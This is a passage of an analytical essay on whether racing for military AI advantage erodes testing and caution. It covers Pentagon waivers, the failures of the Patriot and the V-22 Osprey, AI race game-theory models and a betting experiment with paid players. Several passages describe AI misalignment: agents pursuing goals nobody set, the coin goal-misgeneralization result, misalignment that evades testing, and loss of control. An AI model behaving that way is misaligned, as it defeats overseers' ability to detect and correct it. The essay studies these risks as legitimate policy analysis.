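
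Defenders of the strategy reasonably answer that nobody can estimate these risks well, and that an official who insists on six more months of trials is also guessing how likely war is to come first. Officials may also be biased towards waiting, because investigators can trace an accident to the person who approved the weapon but will rarely trace a lost battle to a weapon that arrived late. This is a good argument for weighing the dangers of delay, but it does not show that delay is the greater danger for every system.

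The waivers raise a more practical difficulty, because Hegseth's list of blockers combines different kinds of barriers. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were overdue for removal. A single authorization to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and reviewers examine a fixed version of the software, which for a fast-changing AI model is often obsolete before they finish. Kane and Chaudhry would grant provisional approval and keep monitoring the system. But authorization only determines whether software endangers the network it runs on. Testers still have to find out whether a model does what its vendor claims and how it fails, and Kane and Chaudhry would not relax that testing at all.

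A board that waives a duplicate security review may save a year at little risk, but waiving a trial of how often a model mistakes a bus for a tank saves time by leaving the error rate unknown. The board cannot override a statute, and Steckler notes that federal law requires operational testing. But the Pentagon's own rules fill in much of the detail, and the board can waive those. A sensible board could waive only paperwork, though Hegseth did not tell it to limit itself that way.

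The contract terms are similarly ambiguous. In the Harvard debate, some students argued that no maker of artillery or rifles has a veto over how soldiers use the weapons, and that commanders and their lawyers already decide what is lawful. That is a sound reply to a company that wants to make military policy. But a model can perform badly at a lawful use, and a company's restriction may reflect what its engineers know about those limits. If the Pentagon removes the restriction, its own testers have to find the limits instead.

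Hegseth also left "alignment" undefined. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from CNAS, which also published Danzig's report, found that the Pentagon's AI lexicon defines it as whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". Under that definition, a misaligned model could be a chatbot with political opinions that Hegseth dislikes, and he does complain of ideological "tuning" elsewhere in the memorandum. It could also be an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it. An official might accept the chatbot for the sake of speed but refuse the agent.

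A defender could say that every existing model is imperfectly aligned, so an official who insisted on perfection would field nothing. The CNAS paper itself calls the urgency of recent American policy appropriate, but it warns that misalignment may not show up in testing. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. The agent appeared to learn the task, but when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and kept going right. CORONA's engineers knew within days that a flight had failed, whereas officers using a misaligned system might see months of good results before the fault appeared.

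The case for speed is stronger where mistakes do little harm and staff can spot them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives examples from office work, such as drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks and predicting when aircraft will need maintenance. A clerk can correct a bad contract before anyone signs it. There is much less opportunity to correct an AI agent that helps carry out strikes, yet Hegseth set the same 30-day target for new models in both kinds of work.

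## The view that lasting advantage depends on reliable systems

Some writers on military technology doubt that testing reduces a state's lead, though people who fear that competition erodes caution and people who fear delay mostly agree that it does. These writers argue that commanders can't plan operations with a weapon whose behavior they can't predict, so a state that wants to win has a selfish reason to test. Many also think that a lead goes to the force that uses a technology widely, even if another force fielded it first.

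### Weapons that soldiers switch off

Suppose an artillery unit's shells nearly always land within 100 meters of the target. Infantry can then advance behind the barrage at a known distance. But if a few shells unpredictably land 500 meters short, the infantry has to stay much farther back and loses most of the benefit of the accurate shells.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, a highly automated American air defense system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS (2017) examined both incidents for lessons about autonomous weapons, and Paul Scharre, the think tank's executive vice president and a former Army Ranger, discussed them again in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). People were "in the loop" both times, but because of the automation they poorly understood what the system was doing. After the second shootdown, the US military effectively took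 the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Scharre called this loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the incidents themselves, because the force lost the use of the whole system.

Armed forces can be careful while competing hard, as the US Navy was with its nuclear reactors. But they can also be slow to respond to failures. Commanders withdrew the Patriot missile system only after it had destroyed a second friendly aircraft.

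### Using a technology widely

Michael Horowitz, who has urged the Pentagon to accept more risk in procurement, developed what he calls adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, a state that wants to adopt a military innovation needs the money to buy or build it and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Britain, for example, was the first to innovate with aircraft carriers, but it gave responsibility for naval aviation to the Royal Air Force and fell behind Japan and the United States. Horowitz (2018) extended the argument to AI, which he compared to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a specific weapon. He expected AI's effect on military power to depend largely on organizational decisions that armed forces had not yet made.

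In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe develop the comparison with electricity in more detail. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has uses in many fields, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change to suit it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The main gains came after they rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe found the same slow pattern in armed forces. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too small to exploit electrification as Britain did. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

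They disagree with Horowitz about how long a lead might last. He expected commercial technologies such as AI to spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, while they expect the advantage to stay with countries that have a strong civilian industry. Scharre (2026) is closer to Horowitz, arguing in the Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future* that another offset strategy "will not work" because Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. Scharre also cites Stephen Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were, on average, less than three years apart in military technology.

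On either account, a force that needs years to reorganize around a model gains little by fielding it a few months early. A two-month trial therefore sacrifices little advantage, provided that training and planning continue during it. The reasoning is weaker for a narrower invention such as a nuclear weapon, which can matter a great deal in very small numbers.

An organization might adopt a technology faster by dropping its test rules, so the theory of diffusion does not by itself favor testing. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) warned that if lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers decide what counts as trustworthy AI, they will make it easier to assign blame than to win wars, and adoption will stay low. The case for testing also depends on the claim that unreliability keeps people from using a system. For example, if a model saves each user four hours a week but only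 a fifth of the staff trust it enough to use it, it saves less time overall than a more limited model that everyone trusts and that saves each person one hour.

### Scharre's middle position

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) used a definition by the scholar Michael Wallace to conclude that competition over military AI was not an arms race. Under that definition, pressure from a rival pushes growth in military spending above 10 percent a year after inflation, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. But Wallace's test could miss intense competition over one technology. AI's share of the budget was so small that a tenfold increase in AI spending in a single year would have raised the whole budget by only about 6 percent.

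Scharre warned of a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others do or might. Armed forces may accept an unreliable weapon if they want it badly enough, because they are used to accidents. Accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services.

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager admitted that a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The case shows that an armed force may skip tests that protect its own people, but the deadline the manager cited came from the budget, not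 from competition with a rival.

A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee thorough testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight.

Scharre took a position between people who think competition erodes caution and people who trust military self-interest to preserve it. He thought that armed forces want systems they can trust and might manage AI adequately without competition. But he feared that the wish to field AI before a rival could outweigh their interest in reliability. He wanted states to strengthen that interest by investing in testing, and to stop telling each other that they were in an arms race.

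By 2026 he was putting more weight on speed. He praised the Pentagon's January strategy for its focus on speed and welcomed its use of a board to waive rules, but added that "speed alone won't be enough" and that AI assurance would have to catch up. He also wanted staff to be free to experiment and make mistakes. He blamed slow procurement, bureaucracy and military cultures that resist change for holding adoption back, and disagreed that ethics policies were doing so. Flournoy (2023), a former under secretary of defense who also wanted faster adoption, pointed to a shortage of technical experts. If they are right, relaxing safety rules would save little time.

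### How a rushed evaluation could backfire

Kane and Chaudhry apply the argument to the Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days. They welcome the removal of barriers but consider it only half of what is needed. They point out that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects. They expect AI to remain confined to a few enthusiastic offices unless the Pentagon also builds up its policies, workforce and infrastructure.

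Proponents of this view point out that a model's reliability varies between tasks. On one benchmark, leading models invented facts in answer to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When the question concerned something that doesn't exist, they made up an answer up to 94 percent of the time. Operators who don't know where a model fails learn to distrust it and then bypass it. Shortening an evaluation to deliver a model on time therefore "undercuts its own purpose", because nobody relies on the model. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

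Kane and Chaudhry also warn that officers may defer too readily to a model that gives fluent recommendations with exact coordinates, a tendency known as automation bias. This is compatible with their warning about distrust, since some officers who don't know a model's limits can trust it too much while others trust it too little. But only distrust slows adoption. If officers trust a faulty model, its use spreads quickly and the Pentagon has no immediate reason to test it better.

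Early evidence suggests that overtrust may be the more common problem. More than a million Pentagon users had tried AI models by mid-2026, according to Scharre. In the war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Such heavy use is hard to reconcile with a prediction that officers would bypass the model, though it does not prove that they trusted it too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concluded from three case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, goes further, arguing that even a reliable model is not enough if the people and machines using it can't adapt together when conditions change.

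### Why officials overrate new weapons

Self-interest leads to good testing only if officials suspect that a weapon might be unreliable, and they often don't. Lin (2026) argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that American planners tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The essay is part of a roundtable in Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability* (2026), an issue on emerging technologies.

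Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, gives several reasons. Program managers compete for money, so they have little incentive to be frank about faults. Military culture prizes a "can-do" attitude, which can make a warning sound like defeatism. People also demand much less evidence for conclusions they like. In a podcast about the essay, Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), Lin added that large programs are especially prone to bias because nobody fully understands their details. He draws on Kendrick Kuo's argument that innovation is riskiest when a country's commitments exceed its resources, because a technological shortcut is then most tempting. States adopt offset strategies for much the same reason.

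Planners may also believe that one new weapon will permanently settle a competition, a belief Lin calls the "fallacy of the last move". In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird described missiles with several independently aimed warheads as the last frontier of American nuclear advantage. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads.

Some of Lin's examples show waste rather than danger. The US Navy spent about $500 million on an electromagnetic rail gun before canceling it in 2021, partly because the barrel wore out too fast, but no crew ever had to depend on it in battle. His AI example, from the Pentagon's Project Maven program for analyzing drone and satellite images, is more worrying. Developers trained an experimental missile-detection algorithm on oblique views of a single missile. When testers ran it on images of several missiles from almost directly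 overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, yet it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. The test exposed the fault, but an officer who saw only the confidence score would have had no warning.

Lin acknowledges that AI sometimes succeeds, as with an Air Force system that predicts failures in more than 3,000 aircraft. He recommends correcting for optimism with independent technical reviews early in a program, and with funding released in stages as the weapon is shown to work. For cheap equipment, he also supports quick experiments by the units that will use it, much as advocates of learning from use do.

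### Failures that users don't see

The argument from self-interest assumes that the people who would suffer from a failure can influence how a weapon is designed and tested. Ding disputes this in *Machine Failing*, which traces many software faults to contractors and procurement officials who consult users too late. An Army psychologist told him that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface and soldiers had to use it "whether they like it or not". *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) similarly warns that officers can approve AI-enhanced systems without trusting them.

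Users also can't learn much about rare accidents from their own experience. Suppose a targeting system makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 uses, and a unit uses it 1,000 times during one officer's command. The chance that the unit sees at least one such error is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 percent, so about nine in ten officers in this position would finish their tours without seeing one.

Other defects appear only in war. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted crews would leave the system running for so long. The Army had good reason to want the Patriot to work, but its contractor misjudged how soldiers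 would use it.

States have even less reason to test for harm that would fall on others. The Stuxnet worm infected computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards kept it from doing collateral damage. Russia released the NotPetya worm against Ukraine in 2017 without such safeguards, and it caused $10 billion in damage around the world. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, the Pentagon has sharply cut both its work on protecting civilians and its testing of major weapons. Narrow self-interest could explain the cut to civilian protection, but weapons tests also protect American troops, so the cut to testing is evidence against this view.

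An unreliable system may even win if it is fast enough, which would give a state a military reason to tolerate unreliability. Robert Work asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its rivals' autonomous weapons made decisions "faster, even if they're bad".

Commanders would have good reason to reject a misaligned AI system, but their own experience with it might give them little warning.

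### What the three views predict

The three views lead to different predictions about what states do. Their advocates have said less about secrecy than about testing, so the predictions about secrecy are partly inferences from their other arguments.

| | Seeking a decisive lead erodes caution | Delay is the greater danger | Lasting advantage depends on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | States demand less verification of weapons they consider decisive | Early users find and fix faults faster than long trials would | States test well for failures their own forces would notice, but less well for rare faults and harm to others |
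| Secrecy | Secrecy hides failures and weakens people who object | Secrecy protects a lead and helps programs avoid slow approvals | Secrecy keeps users and critics from finding faults, and slows adoption |
| Adversaries | Rivals copy the weapon and cut their own tests | Rivals exploit any pause | Rivals soon obtain similar technology, and the force that uses it best gains the advantage |
| AI | Officials accept unverified behavior, including possible misalignment | Late fielding costs more than imperfect AI does | Forces bypass or withdraw AI systems whose failures they don't understand |

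## What models and experiments show about racing and risk

A short calculation shows how the prospect of a decisive advantage could lead officials to accept more danger even if they learn nothing new about a weapon. More elaborate models add a rival making the same calculation, and one experiment put paid volunteers in a similar position.

### A threshold for skipping tests

Suppose that a state is deciding whether to skip part of the verification of a new weapon. Skipping it raises the state's chance of winning the competition by *q*. Losing is worse than winning by an amount *V*. Skipping also adds *p* to the chance of a disaster, which would cost the state *D*. On average the state gains *qV* and loses *pD*, so skipping pays if *qV* is larger than *pD*. The highest added risk worth accepting is therefore

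*p* = *qV* / *D*.

Suppose that skipping the tests raises a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points (*q* = 0.1), rather than guaranteeing a win as assumed earlier, and that the state would lose 1,000 units in a disaster. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real values.

| How much worse losing is than winning (*V*) | Highest acceptable added risk of disaster |
|---|---|
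| 100 | 1% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 (as bad as the disaster) | 10% |

The weapon and the skipped tests are the same in every row of the table. An official who expects the weapon to give a useful edge belongs near the top. If someone persuades her that it will settle the rivalry for good, she moves towards the bottom and accepts up to ten times the risk. Calling an advantage "decisive" raises *V*, which is the first of the four mechanisms by which seeking a decisive lead is said to erode caution.

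*D* covers only the state's own loss. If other countries would lose another 4,000 units in the disaster, a government that counted everyone's losses would accept a risk of at most 2 percent in the last row, instead of 10 percent.

People who think lasting advantage depends on reliable systems would dispute *q*. If commanders switch off a weapon they can't predict, skipping tests may lower the chance of winning, and then no added risk is worth accepting. The race models below can't settle that dispute because they all assume safety reduces speed or performance. Officials also have to guess *p*, and the tests they want to skip would help them estimate it.

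The value of winning (*V*) and the damage from a disaster (*D*) may also rise together. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, that it would give a decisive military advantage, also implies that the race is extremely dangerous. They fear war, loss of control, and damage to liberal democracy. If both *V* and *D* double, the acceptable risk stays the same, so an official who accounts only for the increase in *V* will accept too much risk.

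### The basic race model

The threshold treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but the rival is also deciding how much to test. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) address this with a small game in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but thought it could apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

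A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same as *V*/*D* in the threshold, and the three rows of the table above correspond to enmities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

The maximum capability *µ* determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If *µ* is small, all the teams have similar capabilities, so a weak one can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions. If *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so teams have less reason to take risks.

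Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety. When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. The formula is easiest to understand for bitter enemies, with *e* = 1. The weaker team has nothing to lose from a disaster, so it drops all its precautions. The stronger team can then spend only its lead on safety if it still wants to win.

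If two such enemies have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, where the maximum is 2, the gap between them is 0.4. The winner's safety is therefore 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If each team instead knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. For two bitter enemies, this is half of each team's capability. The stronger team chooses 0.8, still wins, and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose *µ* / (*en*), which equals 1 here, so there is no risk of disaster.

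In this example, information increases the risk because the stronger team learns that a rival is close behind. A team that knows only that it is strong expects to win anyway, so it can be careful. Information can also reduce the risk. If the weaker team had a capability of 0.4, the gap would be 1.2, and a leader that knew this would choose complete safety. But over all possible pairs, information adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes a big risk only if every team is weak. That happens less often than the winner having a close rival, which is enough to make it take a big risk when teams know each other's capabilities.

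The formulas give these average chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the risk by more than 40% in the two cases where any risk exists. Adding three teams raises the risk a great deal, although extra teams can reduce it when *µ* is higher and each team knows only its own capability. The percentages depend entirely on the assumptions, so comparisons between cells are more useful than the individual numbers.

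Competition among companies can work similarly. In the model of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same resources among more competitors shifts spending from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

### Luck, secrecy and enmity

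The best score always wins in the basic model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states racing for a dangerous military technology and gave the weaker one some chance of winning. They call the importance of a lead the race's "decisiveness" (*m*). A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5, and more than 99 percent when *m* is 50.

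This is different from a decisive advantage, which concerns how much the winner gets. The prize may be enormous even when luck largely determines who wins it. In the threshold, a higher *m* raises *q* because a small cut in safety increases the chance of winning by more, while a more valuable prize raises *V*. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that either change usually makes the race more dangerous.

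Enmity depends on the weapon as well as on hostility between the states. A state that loses a race for a slightly better fighter jet is only slightly worse off, so it has little reason to cut corners even against a bitter rival. The same state might take large risks to avoid losing a race for a weapon that could transform the balance of power.

Luck affects whether open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy. In one simulation, it was more dangerous only when *m* was above 6, and safer below that. A close rival is less alarming when cutting corners does little to improve the odds of winning, and a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing. Under secrecy, a state that considers itself weak can't see how far ahead its rival is, so it keeps taking risks.

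The advice to governments therefore depends on *m*, which they can hardly measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early in a field's development and high once engineers know what works. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger. An official who believes the hype will overestimate how much skipping a test improves the odds of winning.

They offer four historical cases, one for each combination of secrecy or openness with a wide or narrow gap. In the late 1950s, for example, Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have. American planners believed they were behind and built rapidly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This fits the prediction that secrecy can lead a state to take risks if it thinks it is losing. But a large arsenal is not necessarily a poorly tested one, and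 a single case per prediction can only illustrate the model.

The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In one extension, the loser's trials are dangerous too, and both states take less care because neither gets the full benefit of its own precautions. In another, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy, because its rival's carelessness makes caution less worthwhile, even though its own view of the danger is the same.

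In all this work, "information" means knowledge of who is ahead, not knowledge of a weapon's faults, which secrecy may also restrict. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. Keeping a program secret might alarm a rival less but also hide more of the program's failures.

### States that fall behind

A state can also wait to field a weapon until it understands it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice over time. Two states gain knowledge of a technology at random intervals. In each period, a state can wait or field the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it has learned more, it can also field a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has completely mastered the technology can use it without risk.

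In this model, the danger is sometimes greatest when one state is behind, rather than when the two are level. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of success, it uses the technology it has despite the risk. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it waits. Catching up would make the laggard safer, because it would have learned to get the same performance at less risk. The leader may also hurry, to win before the laggard causes a disaster that would harm them both.

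For a state pursuing an offset, a moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival may be more dangerous than no lead. A very large lead can be safe because the rival gives up, but the state has to go through a moderate lead first.

The model also shows how safety research can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always field their most powerful version of the weapon if the risk of disaster at each attempt is below about 17 percent. If the risk is above about 20 percent, neither does so until it has mastered the technology. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to field a weapon they would otherwise have held back, making a disaster more likely overall. If the states are hostile enough to field the weapon anyway, making it safer reduces the chance of disaster.

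Stafford and colleagues calculated these results for the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states might do worse. The effects of a gap, a safety improvement or more information depend on the circumstances, but raising enmity never makes the race safer in their model or in those of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues. This result is the best theoretical support for the claim that seeking a decisive lead erodes caution, because a larger prize raises enmity in the sense these models use. However, it follows closely from the assumption that states can trade safety for a better chance of winning.

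### When self-interest favors a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it as safe as possible. Neither can set an exact level of safety, which real governments can't do either. A state that pauses can still win later, but a rival that races gains speed. The paper assumes, based on surveys of AI researchers, that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would be ruinous for both states.

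In an example with two equally capable states, a winner-take-all prize, and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, each state has an even chance of winning if both pause, and there is no risk of disaster. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises 18 points to about 68 percent, and the chance of disaster rises to about 10 percent (15 percent of 68). By the threshold, racing is worthwhile only if a disaster is less than about 1.8 times as bad as losing.

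If the rival is already racing, joining in adds only about 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, because the rival's racing already creates much of the risk. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that racing is then the better choice unless a disaster is more than about 3.2 times as bad as losing.

If a disaster is less than 1.8 times as bad as losing, both states race. If it is more than 3.2 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause only if the other will. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and think it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. When one state is ahead, it may also pause while the laggard keeps racing, because caution slows the leader down and gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

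A pause is harder to achieve when there is less uncertainty about building superintelligence. If that uncertainty is halved, the two figures rise from 1.8 and 3.2 to about 2.6 and 9.9. A state would then have to consider a disaster nearly ten times as bad as losing the race before it would pause alone.

Cooperation is fragile in other models too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the standard theory of investment, in which it is better to wait when a decision is costly, irreversible and uncertain, but concludes that competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. An extreme version of the previous example shows how this could happen. If the rival will cause the same disaster anyway, joining the race adds nothing to *p*, so the size of *D* doesn't affect the decision.

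*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to an all-out race. Under some conditions, permanent racing is the only equilibrium. Faster progress in safety, greater patience and a greater danger of disaster all favor a slower pace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) likewise suggests that adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

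Whether this makes a pause likely depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls, AI safety summits and new government safety institutes. Most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon's January 2026 instruction to treat slowness as more dangerous than imperfect alignment is evidence against their claim. Two of the authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The model shows that a self-interested state could choose to pause, which critics had denied, but it assumes that both states agree on how bad a disaster would be.

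### An experiment with paid players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

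A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the player's choices that had been Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30 percent chance.

In a game of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

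Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent to choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60 percent, but both groups chose it about 56 percent of the time. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played the race, but it didn't.

The experimenters added the 10 percent group after seeing that players did not behave as their original model had predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than those in the other groups. Two players who both chose Unsafe here could expect to earn slightly more than two who both chose Safe, so their choices don't indicate recklessness. More strikingly, players in the 90 percent group chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though a pair that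 always did so would lose most of what it could have earned safely.

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did, as one would expect in a race to the bottom. In one of their models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. But each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the opponent's last move.

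The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full models, and barely (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The first result fits the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues, but it would have to be predicted in advance and confirmed in another experiment before anyone relied on it.

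### From players to states

An experiment like this can show that people cut corners in response to a rival, which is hard to establish from history. It can also show that people who take more risks in a race do not necessarily take more risks in general, so having careful officials may not be enough to keep a race safe.

The experiment can't show how much risk a state would accept. A player who chose Unsafe risked a few pounds and needed nobody's permission. A defense ministry has testers, lawyers and commanders who may object, and its leaders may face voters or a court after an accident. These institutions could make a state more cautious than the players, but they could also make it less cautious, because the people who approve a weapon are often not the ones it endangers. Since the winner bore the whole loss from a setback, the experiment also provides no evidence about harm to others,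 which the threshold leaves out of *D*.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but gave every player the same competition with a rival, so they can't say how much safer people would have been without a race. A group of players who developed the same technology alone, at the same speeds and risks, would have provided that comparison.

The experiment also does not measure the effect of a decisive prize, because the winner always received 100 units. Older experiments on contests come closer. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize several in which people often took greater risks when the winner received a larger share of the prize, or when they were unlikely to win. These findings support the idea that a higher *V* makes people take more risks, though the participants were competing for money and had no weapon to test.

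Neither the models nor the experiment isolates the effect of wording. All the players read that they were competing for technological supremacy, and none read a neutral version. This evidence therefore does not test Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern that talk of a race leads people to cut corners, or the idea that officials accept more unverified behavior when AI is called the next offset.

A survey experiment could test both ideas fairly cheaply. Researchers would give defense officials the same intelligence about a rival and the same trial results for a weapon, but describe the weapon to one group as an upgrade, to another as the next offset, and to a third as essential to winning a race. Each official would then say how many more trials they would require before fielding it. All three descriptions would have to state the same military benefit, or the researchers could not separate the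 effect of the label from the effect of a larger *V*.

If half of the officials would waive a trial after reading the neutral description and 60 percent would after reading about a race, such a survey would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A wargame with a few dozen players could show how officials argue for a waiver and who objects, but it would be far too small to measure an effect of that size.

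## Nuclear weapons and missiles: what was fielded before it was proven

Arthur Compton, who was in charge of research for the project that built the first atomic bomb, later described a risk threshold much like the one in the race models. In July 1942 Edward Teller told a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, that the heat of a fission explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer told Compton. In 1959 Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

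If Compton really set that limit, it was the earliest explicit statement of how much catastrophic risk was acceptable in the nuclear age. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on an average day. The "double-digit risk" that *Superintelligence Strategy* says officials might come to tolerate is more than 30,000 times larger.

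The number is doubtful because Buck published it 17 years after the event. Hans Bethe, who checked Teller's idea in 1942, maintained that nobody had put a probability on it, because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. Burning air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. Teller and two colleagues reached much the same conclusion in a formal report dated August 1946, a year after the first explosion, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and rested on few experiments. The physicists seem to have investigated the danger and gone ahead once they thought they had ruled it out. Their motive was fear of a German bomb, although Germany had surrendered by the time they tested their own.

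### The New Look and the price of delay

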